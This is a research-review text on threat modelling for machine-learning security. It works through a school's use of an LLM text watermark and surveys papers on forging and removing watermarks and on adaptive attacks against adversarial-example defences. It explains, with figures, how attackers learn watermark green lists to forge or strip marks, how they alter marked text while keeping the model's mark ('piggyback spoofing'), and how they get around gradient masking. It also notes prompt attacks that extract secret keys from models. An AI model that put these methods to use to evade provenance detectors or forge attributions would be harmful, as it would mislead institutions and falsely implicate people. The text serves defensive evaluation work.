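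Their statistical test supports a narrower claim than the one about origin, because it tests the hypothesis that the writer did not know the red-list rule. A high $z$ is strong evidence against that hypothesis, but a person who knows the rule can choose green words too. Schneier (1999) argued in *Attack Trees* that "security" means nothing until one also asks "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" The exact answer to the first question here is that the low false-alarm rate holds for writers who do not know the rule.

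### Drawing the diagram and applying STRIDE

Suppose a school runs its pupils' essays through the detector. A first diagram has three interactors (the standard name for people and systems outside the software): the model's user, a teacher, and the student whose name is on the essay. The user and the student may be the same person, but they need separate boxes because the detector can't determine whether they are. The diagram also has two processes (the generator and the detector) and one data store (the key). Seven flows connect these elements: the prompt, the generated text, the essay sent to the teacher, the essay sent to the detector, the verdict, and the key sent to each process.

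Hernan and colleagues give rules for checking such a diagram. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. A process must carry data from a person to a disk. Similar elements inside one trust boundary can share a symbol, and a diagram should not show both sides of a boundary in detail. The school's diagram breaks the first rule, because two processes read the key and nobody writes it. The correction adds an engineer and the program the engineer uses to create the key, which introduces an attacker the first diagram left out.

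The trust boundaries separate the model's user from the provider, the provider from the teacher who submits text to the detector, the teacher from whoever hands in an essay, and the engineer from the rest of the provider's staff. At each boundary, the researcher asks who could act there and why. A user would edit generated text to hide where it came from. Someone who dislikes the student or the provider would want innocent text to trigger the detector. A person with access to the detector could submit many variants of a text and learn from the results.

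STRIDE then provides a second pass. Each threat type is the failure of a property that the system should have, and each applies only to some kinds of element:

| Threat | Property it breaks | Applies to | Example for the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | authentication | processes, interactors | someone passes off their own writing as the model's |
| Tampering | integrity | flows, stores, processes | a user rewrites marked text until the mark is gone |
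| Repudiation | non-repudiation | processes, interactors | the user then denies having used the model |
| Information disclosure | confidentiality | flows, stores, processes | repeated queries to the detector reveal which tokens are green |
| Denial of service | availability | flows, stores, processes | an outsider floods the detector with requests |
| Elevation of privilege | authorisation | processes | an outsider takes over the program that creates keys |

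The corrected diagram has four interactors, three processes, one store and nine flows, which makes $4\times2 + 3\times6 + 1\times3 + 9\times3 = 56$ questions. Most have uninteresting answers. One of the useful ones is whether anybody could spoof the student. A classmate could do this by handing in an essay under the student's name.

STRIDE lists kinds of harm, so the researcher still has to supply the attacker's knowledge, budget and patience. It also examines elements one at a time. Hernan and colleagues admit they cannot show that components that are safe separately stay safe in combination, and observe that threats often appear only when someone joins two systems and breaks an assumption behind one of them. One reason Kirchenbauer and colleagues give for detecting machine-written text is to keep it out of future training data. In that use, a false alarm removes one document from the training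 data, but a school that connects the same detector to its disciplinary procedure gives people a motive to cause false alarms. Controlled studies have found that people miss many threats even with the checklist.

### Attack trees and catalogues of attacks

STRIDE works outwards from the parts of a system. An attack tree works backwards from a goal. The goal is the root, and the branches are different ways of reaching it. For someone who wants a student's own essay to look machine-written, a small tree might be:

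- Goal: the teacher concludes that the student used the model.
  - Get marked text to the teacher under the student's name.
    - Hand in genuine output from the model.
    - Ask the model to reword the student's essay, and swap the two versions.
    - Reword the essay with another program that imitates the mark. This requires the key or a good guess at the green lists.
  - Change the verdict.
    - Run the detector, or bribe the person who does.
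    - Forge the detector's report.

The tree shows that the accuser has two routes that need no technical skill. A textbook chapter, also called *Attack Trees* (2014), recommends trees both for finding threats and for organising threats found in other ways. Engineers can also reuse trees. Hernan and colleagues apply a general tree for tampering with a data flow to their imaginary sales system, and find an attack that their discussion had overlooked, in which a salesperson submits the same valid sales figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. However, a tree lists only ways to reach the goal at its root, so it leaves out attacks with other goals.

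Catalogues of attacks on machine learning can suggest such goals. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) move the usual trust boundary by advising engineers to assume that attackers have compromised both the training data and its supplier. The guidance gives countermeasures, a parallel from traditional security and a severity rating for each attack, along with long lists of questions for the review. Two of these questions point to attackers on the watermark. One is what it would take to make a model return a result that causes the service to turn away legitimate users, which describes a false accuser. The other is whether an attacker could damage the provider's reputation by making its product do certain things, which is a reason to forge the mark on offensive text. The guidance includes examples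 of similar malice, such as trolls who misuse a word until the system bans it, locking out people with that name. Its questions concern a provider's own products and services, so the researcher has to work out how they apply to text that has already left the provider.

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2020), a research group, analysed a generic machine-learning system as a baseline for more detailed work on specific systems. It found 78 risks in nine components. Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems* lists the components as raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, trained model, inference algorithm and outputs. The institute's co-founder, McGraw, later presented a similar analysis of language models with 81 risks, 23 of which concern the "black box" models that other companies build on. The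 nine components are useful for covering a system from raw data to outputs, but for the watermark they miss the forger and the accuser, who act after the outputs have left the system.

MITRE ATLAS and AI 100-2, the taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, help mainly with names and known techniques. ATLAS organises the techniques that attackers use against AI systems (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*). The NIST taxonomy defines the types of attack and the stages at which they happen. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) says that NIST's guidelines leave the system's owner to decide which threats matter most. Either catalogue can remind a researcher of a technique, but a school would still have to work out which of its pupils would want to use it.

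Two other aids grade attackers and rank attacks. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) grades attackers by resources, from amateurs to the best-equipped state operations. Its scale is meant for theft of a model's parameters but also works for theft of the watermark key. It is little help with attackers who don't need to steal either, such as the classmate with a copied essay. FRAME, a method by Shapira and colleagues, has the system's owner fill in a questionnaire about one threat actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. It then ranks attacks by how feasible they are for that actor, how much harm they would do and how often they have succeeded in published experiments. The owner chooses the actor, so FRAME can rank attacks only for actors the owner has already thought of.

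### Shortening the list and recording the exclusions

Some attackers on the list now overlap. A user who has worked out some of the green lists can do everything that a user who only rewrites the text can do. If the detector is open to the public, an attacker who can query it can do everything that an attacker with the same aim but no access can do.

The same key produces the mark and detects it, so anyone who holds the key can always forge the mark. An insider with the key is at least as capable as almost every other attacker, but the school would learn nothing about forgery from testing that insider. The origin claim therefore has to exclude the key holder, and the researcher should test the strongest forger without a key. The removal claim can include the key holder, because a mark could in principle survive editing by someone who knows exactly where it is.

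The person who floods the detector with requests also comes off the list, because neither claim covers the detector's availability. Five attackers remain, and the last column of the table gives their status in the 2023 paper.

| Attacker | Aim and access | Decision and reason | In Kirchenbauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remover | A user wants to pass off marked text as their own. Has the model's output and other language models. | Test, including a user who has studied the mark. | Considered and tested, but only without knowledge of the lists |
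| Forger | An outsider wants human text, or text from another model, to trigger the detector. Can query the marked model. | Test. A success refutes the origin claim. | Omitted |
| Detector querier | Wants to learn the lists in order to remove or forge the mark. Also gets yes-or-no answers from the detector. | Test if the detector is public. Exclude if only the provider can use it. | Considered for removal, untested |
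| Key holder | An engineer, or a firm licensed to run the detector, wants to forge or remove the mark or rig verdicts. | Exclude forging and rigged verdicts, which no watermark with a shared key can stop; restrict and log access. Test removal. | Removal analysed but untested; forging omitted |
| False accuser | Wants a student or the provider to take the blame. Has marked text and perhaps the victim's own writing. | Test forged text and lightly edited marked text. Exclude genuine output under a false name, because the detector cannot identify who wrote the prompt. | Omitted |

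Step 8 can use the standard of Allahbakhsh and colleagues, who count a failure as a successful attack only if it involves a feasible path, an explicit threat model, observable behaviour and harm to something the system was supposed to achieve. They also want testers to report how often an attack works, because AI systems behave partly at random. The remover succeeds if the detector no longer responds and the text keeps its meaning and quality. The forger succeeds if the detector responds to text that reads well and says what the forger wanted.

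Researchers trying to break a watermark should assume the attacker has as little access as possible, because any attacker with more access could use the same attack.

### What the 2023 paper considered

Kirchenbauer and colleagues took removal seriously. They assumed an attacker who moves second, knows that the watermark exists and may change the text in any way. In the public version this attacker also knows every detail of the lists. For that case they gave a calculation. Take 1,000 tokens from a strict version of the watermark that never uses a red token, and let the attacker change 200 of them. Each change can turn two tokens red, the changed one and its successor, whose list depends on it. At worst, 600 green tokens remain, and with half the vocabulary green,

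$$z = \frac{600 - 500}{\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 6.3$$

The detector still responds. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concluded that removing the mark from a long text requires changing about a quarter of the tokens.

The experiment used a weaker attacker, who didn't know the lists. This attacker replaced random words in passages of about 200 tokens with suggestions from T5, a smaller language model. The detector caught 98.4% of the passages before the attack. It caught 81.9% after the attacker replaced up to a tenth of the tokens, 35.3% at three-tenths and 9.4% at half. At three-tenths, the attack also reduced the text's quality, roughly tripling its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text.

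They also described attacks that they did not run. In one, a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. The generator had used the emojis to choose the lists, so the remaining words are green only by chance. They also discussed an attacker who sends the detector many variants of one text, and recommended monitoring queries and limiting their rate. They excluded rewriting by hand from the threat model because it takes a lot of work. They recorded this exclusion properly, but a school would want to reconsider it, since a student can do the work in an evening.

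The paper's appendix defines adversarial behaviour as efforts to remove the watermark by someone who is using machine-generated text. Although this definition could be read as deliberately excluding forgery, the paper neither mentions forgery nor gives a reason to exclude it. Forgery also bears directly on the claim that marked text is machine-written, so the forger is an omitted attacker by this report's definitions.

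Kirchenbauer and colleagues did consider innocent writers. They worried that other detectors might mislabel the work of non-native speakers, and noticed that a person who keeps repeating a phrase could trigger their own detector by accident, so they counted each repeated phrase only once. They considered false accusations that arise by chance, but not those that someone causes deliberately.

The omission did not last long. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) credits Sadasivan and colleagues with the first thorough discussion of forgery, in 2023, and with a sample text that someone wrote by hand after querying a small model. By 2024, Kirchenbauer's group was itself discussing a trade-off between resistance to forgery and resistance to removal. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the eight steps, because whoever draws the school's diagram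 today has probably heard of forged watermarks and may list the forger more for that reason than because of any rule about data flows.

### Forging and removing watermarks since 2023

Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered an attacker who discovers the lists by brute force, counting which tokens follow which. If the lists depend on the previous $h$ tokens and the vocabulary has $|V|$ entries, the attack takes about $|V|^{1+h}$ tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and $h=1$, this is 2.5 billion, and the number rises steeply with $h$. They suggested basing the lists on more of the preceding tokens, or using several keys.

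A forger does not need every list. Jovanović and colleagues sent a marked model 30,000 prompts and kept the replies, each at most 800 tokens long, so they collected no more than 24 million tokens. They then compared how often a token $T$ follows a given context in the marked replies, $\hat p_w$, with how often it does so in ordinary text from an open model, $\hat p_b$. A token that is more frequent in the marked text is probably green, so they gave it a score:

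$$s(T, \text{context}) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 \min\left(\hat p_w / \hat p_b,\ 2\right) & \text{if } \hat p_w / \hat p_b \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Most sequences of three tokens are too rare for reliable counts, so the attackers combined the scores for the full context with scores for shorter ones. They forged the mark by raising the probability of high-scoring tokens as their own model generated text, and removed it by lowering the probability of those tokens as a paraphrasing program rewrote marked text.

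Their attacker knew the type of watermark but not the key. They defined four levels of access, depending on whether the attacker could query the detector and whether it had unmarked replies from the same model. In the main experiments, the attacker had neither. The main target was a version of the watermark that uses three previous tokens and the candidate token, which researchers had considered safe from forgery. They set the detector to flag one innocent text in a thousand and had GPT-4 reject badly written forgeries. After $42 of queries, 80% to 86% of the texts from one of their attacking models were good enough and triggered the detector. With detector access, an attacker who writes five versions of a text and keeps the best can get close to 100%. Forgery also worked when the provider used several keys.

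They also tested the case in the school example, where the attacker starts with existing unmarked text. A paraphrasing program added the mark to that text at least 74% of the time.

The same scores also helped with removal. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, the paraphraser removed the mark at most 3% of the time on its own, but between 76% and 90% of the time with the scores. Someone who has learned the lists can therefore either forge or remove the mark, although researchers had expected a watermark to resist one or the other, but seldom both. The weakness to forgery, which the 2023 paper left out, also weakened the defence against removal, which the paper had tested.

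Naming an attacker and then excluding it is useful only if the reason for the exclusion is sound. Jovanović and colleagues also attacked Unigram, a watermark with one fixed green list. Its designers had named forgery but judged the risk insignificant, yet the forged texts succeeded 79% to 85% of the time.

More recent results show how much depends on the attack program. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, ran removal and forging attacks under one protocol and counted a success only if an automatic judge also accepted the text. Some of their results, next to those above:

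| Attack | Tested by | Detector fooled | Fooled, with acceptable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge, using learned token scores | Jovanović and colleagues | not comparable | 80–86% |
| Forge, using the same method | Li and colleagues | 0–1% | 0% |
| Forge, using the model's token probabilities (DE-MARK) | Li and colleagues | 98–100% | 47–64% |
| Remove, by asking a language model to rewrite the text | Li and colleagues | 178 of 192 | 170 of 192 |
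| Remove, by editing tokens with the model's probabilities | Li and colleagues | 186 of 191 | 49 of 191 |

The removal figures are for Google's SynthID watermark on two models. The forging figures from Li and colleagues come from a small check on Kirchenbauer's type of watermark, with 100 texts in each of four settings.

The method of Jovanović and colleagues almost never worked in that check. The detector's threshold can't explain this, because Li and colleagues aimed for one false alarm in a hundred, which should make forging easier. The helper models, texts and amount of collected data differed between methods, and any of these could be responsible. DE-MARK, whose attacker has more access, fooled the same type of detector nearly every time. In the removal tests, however, the attacker who could see the model's probabilities produced far fewer acceptable texts than one who asked another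 model to rewrite the passage. The better-informed attacker could have asked for a rewrite too, so a test of that attacker should include the simple attacks.

Li and colleagues also found that learning the lists helped less with removal than it had for Jovanović and colleagues. They compared five removal methods that first learn the lists with the best general rewriting attack in each of four settings. Only one method, B4, did better than the rewriting attack in any setting. It led by 13 and 3 percentage points in two settings and was slightly behind in the other two. Jovanović and colleagues had chosen long texts because ordinary paraphrasing already removes most marks from texts under 400 tokens.

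*DITTO* (2025) notes that earlier research concentrated on learning and removing watermarks and often treated forgery as a by-product. Recent papers have begun to focus on forgery itself. *DITTO* forges a watermark by training another model on the watermarked model's output. The forger in *RLSpoofer* (2026) has neither the detector nor any details of the watermark, which is less access than Jovanović and colleagues assumed.

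Researchers have studied two kinds of false accuser. One targets the provider. Jovanović and colleagues learned the lists from a model that refused every harmful request in their test, then wrote harmful replies with a model that refused 4% of them. Between 83% and 87% of the attempts produced text of acceptable quality that carried the first model's mark. An attacker can also skip the learning and change a few words in genuine marked text, which *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) discusses as "piggyback spoofing". The 2023 paper's figures show why this works. Its marked passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives a $z$ of 8.4. Replacing five tokens spoils at most ten, so $z$ falls no lower than 7.0. Five replacements are enough to reverse a medical recommendation, and the detector would still attribute the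 result to the model.

This attack succeeds because the mark is as hard to remove as claimed, so it also survives malicious edits. *Tracing Provenance* therefore proposes putting two marks in the same text, a robust one that survives edits and a fragile one that edits break. A reader who finds only the robust mark learns that the model wrote the original text and that somebody has since altered it.

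The other accuser targets a person. Some watermarks encode several bits of information, such as the ID of the customer who requested the text, and Jovanović and colleagues warned that a forger could use these to incriminate a particular user. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) presents an attack that shifts such a watermark to a chosen target without the key. As long as nobody can change the ID, a watermark that identifies customers might protect the student in the school example from a classmate who hands in genuine model output under the student's name, because the text would contain the classmate's ID.

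## What reviews of published papers have found

The paper on watermarks by Kirchenbauer and colleagues leaves out the forger, but a single paper cannot show how common such omissions are. Several research groups have each read dozens of papers and recorded how each paper described attackers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on attacking and defending machine-learning systems and also includes case studies from industry.

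The review started from the 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Screening by section headings, titles and abstracts left 131 candidates, and a closer reading reduced these to 88, of which 64 focus on attacks and 24 on defences. The review excluded work on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Two of the review's authors independently answered 12 questions about each paper and then compared their answers.

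Experiments used images in 63% of the papers, and 89% covered only neural networks. About 20% included a real system, meaning a commercial product or a widely used model rather than one the researchers had built for the purpose. The full table of results marks 16 such papers, only one of which proposes a defence.

Four of the 12 questions concern the threat model. They ask whether the attacker knows the model's parameters, knows what kind of input it takes, sees its output, and can read or change the training data. No question asks directly about the attacker's position, and none asks how long the attacker can wait. If a reviewer had applied the same questions to the watermark paper, the answers would have described someone trying to remove the mark, and no question would have prompted the reviewer to ask about forgery.

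Many of the 88 papers describe more than one attacker, and Apruzzese and colleagues recorded only the weakest, because they consider weak attackers more realistic. That makes sense for a paper about an attack, since any attacker with at least the same knowledge and capabilities can succeed too. For a defence, readers would want to know the strongest attacker it stopped, which the table doesn't record. Apruzzese and colleagues also declined to draw trends from the four answers because every paper considers a different scenario, so their review gives no percentage of papers with a missing attacker. They do report that most of the defence papers assume by default that the attacker has perfect knowledge.

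### One label for several attackers

Researchers usually call an attacker who knows everything about the target "white-box", one who knows nothing "black-box", and one with partial knowledge "gray-box". Apruzzese and colleagues found that authors use each of these terms for quite different attackers.

Papers use the same terms for different attackers. Co and colleagues (2019) give their white-box attacker the model's architecture, parameters and training data. Shan and colleagues (2020) also use the term "white box", but their attacker does not have the training data. Hui and colleagues (2021) call nearly the same attacker "gray-box". The black-box attacker in Co and colleagues knows nothing about the model and has no similar data to practise on, while the one in Suya and colleagues (2020) has ready-made models for the same task, possibly trained on similar data.

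| Paper | Label | Knows the model? | Has the training data, or something like it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co and colleagues | white-box | yes | yes |
| Shan and colleagues | white-box | yes | no |
| Hui and colleagues | gray-box | almost everything | no |
| Suya and colleagues (2020) | black-box | no | has models for the same task, perhaps similar data |
| Co and colleagues | black-box | no | no |

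Shan and colleagues were proposing a defence, so the definition of "white-box" affects what they claimed. They wrote that their attacker lacks the training data, so readers of the paper can see that an attacker who has the data is excluded. But if a later survey records only that they considered "white-box" attacks, a reader who uses Co and colleagues' definition will believe that the defence was tested against an attacker who has the data.

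Papers also differ over how much of a system "white-box" and "black-box" describe. Zhao and colleagues (2019) set out to attack "real world object detectors", but they apply the two labels only to the model inside the detector. A deployed detector also contains software that prepares each picture, for example by resizing it. Someone who knows the model but not the resizing step has only partial knowledge of the system, and a description limited to the model leaves out anyone who attacks the resizing step. Xiao and colleagues (2019) carried out such an attack. The resizing step turned their picture into a picture of something else, and the model correctly labelled the resized picture.

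The word "access" is also unclear in some papers. Shan and colleagues give their attacker "direct access" to the model without specifying whether the attacker can read it or change it. An attacker who can read the parameters can use them to compute adversarial examples, while one who can change them could install a backdoor. In a single sentence of their 2020 paper, Suya and colleagues say that the attacker has no access to the target model but has "API access" to it, meaning that the attacker can send it queries.

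Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping terms such as "white box" and "black box". Instead, they want authors to state, for each component of the system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero, and whether the attacker can read the component, write to it or only query it. The problem remains. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a 2026 survey, covers attacks and defences that use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. It describes threat models using each paper's own convention, and lists this practice among the threats to its validity.

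### Attackers that papers never mention

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) provide the closest thing to a count of omitted attackers. They checked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers on machine learning for security tasks such as detecting malware or network intrusions, published over ten years at the same four conferences. The tenth mistake, "inappropriate threat model", is failing to consider attacks on the learning system itself, such as poisoning and evasion. They found it at least partly present in more than half of the papers.

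Two reviewers assessed each paper separately, and a third helped settle disagreements. When they remained unsure, they gave the authors the benefit of the doubt. Before any discussion, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, though this figure covers all ten mistakes together. The reviewers did not count a problem if the authors had narrowed their claims to allow for it, so an attacker the authors had properly excluded should not have added to the total.

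The figure of "more than half" should not be applied to the defences that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. Arp and colleagues chose their 30 papers as representative examples, not at random, and those papers mostly used machine learning as a tool. The builder of a malware detector may never have thought about poisoned training data, but a defence against adversarial examples is designed with at least one attacker in mind.

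Arp and colleagues also surveyed the people who wrote the 30 papers they reviewed. Of the 135 contacted, 49 replied, representing 13 of the papers. Respondents agreed with 63% of the findings on average, and all of them accepted that their paper might contain at least one of the ten mistakes. When asked which mistakes were common in the field, 92% named evaluation only in the laboratory. Poor threat models were not among the four mistakes named most often.

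Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, made a similar study of security research with language models. They covered all 72 such papers from eight security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine mistakes. One of these mistakes concerns an attacker who contributes data, though none is about the threat model as such. Researchers make this mistake when they train a model on text or code from the internet without checking whether anybody has tampered with the data. The reviewers found it in three papers and thought it likely in 17 more. None of the 20 papers discusses the risk.

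Not all of these 20 are cases of an omitted attacker. Some of the 72 papers, for instance, use a language model to find bugs in software, and a poisoned training set may not affect their claims. To count omissions, the reviewers would have had to judge whether successful poisoning would make each paper's claim false.

Evertz and colleagues found a different kind of vagueness in 62 of the papers, which do not fully identify the model used. To test whether this matters, they told several models to keep a key secret and ran 16 types of attack against them, with about 1,000 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against another. For one copy of the open model CodeLlama, the rate rose from 19% to 58% when the parameters were stored in a compressed form. Nobody can check a paper's claim about "GPT-3.5" if the name could mean either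 version, even if the paper describes its attacker exactly.

### Attackers that nobody has simulated

Other reviewers have sorted published attacks by the attacker they assume, to see which kinds are missing. The largest of these reviews is by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*. Suya had supplied one of the conflicting definitions above. The review covers 164 attacks on image classifiers by attackers who cannot see inside the model, and replaces the single word "black-box" with four questions:

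- Can the attacker query the model before the real attempt?
- Does each answer contain only the label, the scores of the top few labels, or all the scores?
- How closely do the attacker's own pictures resemble the training data?
- Does the attacker have enough pictures to train a useful model?

The answers combine into 24 kinds of attacker, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them. Several of the 12 look like ordinary attackers, such as one with a large collection of pictures that only partly resemble the training data, which a person could gather from the internet. Only one of the 164 attacks was designed for a service that returns the top few scores, as many commercial services do.

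Some empty cells in such a table leave no gap in the testing of a defence. For instance, a test against an attacker who sees all the scores also covers one who sees only the top few. An empty cell matters more when the defence works by hiding most of the scores, because the designers have then excluded the attacker who sees them all and need to test against the one who sees the top few.

Suya and colleagues tried to fill this gap by adapting a strong attack to a service that returns only the top label and its score. Their version clearly beat the earlier attack designed for this setting, but it mostly lost to an existing attack that uses only the label. Seeing the score cannot make an attacker weaker, so the algorithms for using it must still be poor.

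Suya and colleagues also showed how comparing attackers with unequal resources can mislead. Tashiro and colleagues had introduced an attack called ODS-RGF, which uses four practice models, and compared it with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave an attacker using Square Attack the same four models. This attacker first tries pictures that fool the practice models, and starts Square Attack only on those that don't fool the target.

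| Attack | Uses practice models? | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after trying the practice models | yes | 100% | 117 |

The published comparison of the two methods assumed attackers with different resources. With equal resources, the older method needed less than a tenth as many queries as the newer one. A company that based its query limit on the published figures would have set it far too high.

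Researchers also tend to stop attacks early. By convention, many run an attack for ten rounds of adjustment, or 40 if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. When Suya and colleagues let one attack continue, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than a slower attack needed for its 40 rounds. Experiments often stop an attack after a few minutes, although most threat models would allow it to run for several hours.

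Papers on federated learning, which Apruzzese and colleagues had set aside, also often leave attackers untested. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences against participants who try to spoil the shared model. About 40% of the papers use only simple attacks, such as mislabelling one's own training examples. A defence that stops mislabelling may still fail against a participant who can alter the updates sent to the server. That participant can match any mislabelling attack by computing an honest update from mislabelled data, but can also send other updates. About 30% of the papers test only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are hard to spoil even without a defence. Khan and colleagues re-evaluated three of the defences and concluded that such choices had produced a false sense of security.

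Some papers instead assume an attacker who is too strong. Khan and colleagues follow earlier studies in letting the attacker control 20% of the participants. That is conceivable with ten hospitals, but in a system of ten million phones it means compromising two million of them. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) raises a related problem. Researchers who ignore the damage an attack does to the model's ordinary performance may call the attack stealthy when the operator would notice it at once.

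Two reviews from 2026 cover attackers who cooperate or wait. Besides running the collusion experiments described earlier, Duddu and colleagues sorted the 40 earlier papers by which attack helps which other attack. Of the 37 pairings in their two tables, 19 had no earlier study. Their search probably made collusion seem to work more reliably than it does, because they looked for phrases such as "poisoning increases" followed by the name of another attack. A paper that reported no increase would have been harder to find.

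Chu coded 116 papers on AI agents by the part of the system under attack and the delay before the harm. Few papers deal with slow attacks on the upper layers, such as those that corrupt an agent's long-term memory or involve secret cooperation between agents. When Chu added 22 papers from May 2025 to April 2026, the number in this group rose by only one. Chu coded each paper by the part of the system it mainly addresses, so the count may miss papers that discuss slow attacks as a secondary topic.

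### What reading papers cannot settle

A reviewer can see that a paper does not mention some attacker, but needs an experiment to find out whether that attacker would have succeeded. The two broadest reviews of mistakes did not run such experiments. Arp and colleagues measured the effects of six of the ten mistakes they listed, for example by showing that a malware detector had partly learned to recognise which app store a program came from, but the threat model was not among the six. Evertz and colleagues ran case studies on vague model names, leaked test data, shortened inputs and training on machine-written text, but not on poisoned data.

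Duddu and colleagues tested five pairings that had all been the same kind of blank in the table. A partner's help made a large difference in one pairing and very little in another, so one cannot assume its effect without testing.

The reviews also miss many defences because of the venues they cover. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 papers cited in 16 earlier reviews. Security conferences and journals had published 90 of the defence papers, and AI conferences and journals 297. The exact proportion may be off because Zhang counted only papers that those reviews cited. But it suggests that Apruzzese and colleagues, who read only papers from security conferences, saw a minority of the field's defences. Their sample also can't show whether authors at AI conferences describe their attackers better or worse.

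### Whether sound papers can add up to a literature with gaps

The reviewers defend the papers they criticise. Arp and colleagues write that all 30 papers they reviewed make excellent contributions. Apruzzese and colleagues write, "Taken individually, all of these papers are correct." They consider it legitimate to test a home-made model on images, and say blind spots arise only because so many researchers do the same.

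This is convincing for attack papers. As Zhang observes, an attack paper only needs to show that an attack can work, whereas a defence paper implicitly makes a claim about every attacker. If researchers break a classifier by altering pictures, the result stands whether or not they also considered poisoning. About 64 of the 88 papers are attack papers.

Apruzzese and colleagues' statement that every paper is correct has weaker support for the 24 defence papers, because whether a defence paper is sound depends on why an attacker is missing from it. A paper that excludes an attacker for a good reason is sound, but one that omits an attacker or leaves it untested may not be. The reviewers did not sort the 24 papers in this way, so their records do not show that all of them are correct.

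Many companies run systems whose decisions ordinary users cannot see, such as a network monitor that silently passes suspicious traffic to an analyst. None of the 16 papers with a real system studied one of these. Apruzzese and colleagues explain that confidentiality agreements usually protect such systems, so each research team had a good reason to study something else. Because they all left these systems out, attackers who cannot see a system's decisions received little attention in research on real systems.

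Conversely, the designers of a defence can leave out an attacker that other papers have described. In one of the 88 papers, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) planted a backdoor by changing the code that trains a model, without touching the training data. If an engineer relies on a paper that considers only attackers who contribute data, and installs a filter for poisoned data, the filter will give no protection against this attack because the training examples are unaltered.

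## Experiments with attackers who know the defence

In a re-test, researchers test a published defence again, against a different or stronger attacker than its designers used. They keep to the limits in the designers' threat model, such as the largest permitted change to a pixel. The best-known re-tests use an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should expect this attacker, and many did, but they tested their defences against a different one.

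### How researchers build an adaptive attack

Most attacks on image classifiers search for the alteration that causes the largest loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts at or near the original picture and repeats one step:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x_i), y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how steeply the loss changes with each pixel, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Proj brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit.

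An adaptive attacker works out what the defence relies on and changes the loss accordingly. If a designer adds a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, the search above may produce pictures that the detector catches easily, because the search targets only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked one such defence by treating the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with one extra label, "adversarial". An ordinary attack that steers a picture towards a particular wrong label then fools both parts at once.

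### Gradient masking

A defence can stop this kind of search without making the model any more robust. In gradient masking, the defence leaves the attack no useful slopes to follow, although pictures that fool the model still exist within the permitted distance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the simple example of an undefended classifier whose output scores are rounded very finely. A tiny change to a pixel doesn't change the rounded scores, so the slope is zero and the search never moves, but the classifier is as easy to fool as before. An attacker can estimate the slope by comparing pictures that are slightly further apart, or delete the rounding step from a private copy of the model.

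Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways in which defences do this, and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real step but calculates the slope as if a smooth approximation had taken its place.
- Others change the picture or the model at random, so the slope from any one run is misleading. The attacker averages the slopes from many runs.
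- A defence may also pass the picture through a very long chain of calculations, in which the slopes shrink to almost nothing or grow enormous. The attacker rewrites the search so that it avoids the chain.

The covering argument helps to detect masking. If attacks that ignore the model's parameters succeed more often than attacks that use them, the attack algorithm that uses them must be failing. Athalye and colleagues list other signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or random guessing that finds adversarial examples the attack missed. They also recommend testing with no limit on how much the attacker may change the picture. An attacker who may replace the whole picture should always succeed, so an attack that still fails is faulty.

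### Ten detectors, 2017

Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed detecting adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. They tried an attacker who didn't know a detector existed, one who knew the detector's type and how its designers had trained it, and one who also had its parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the uninformed attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger algorithm. One detector, which examines the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

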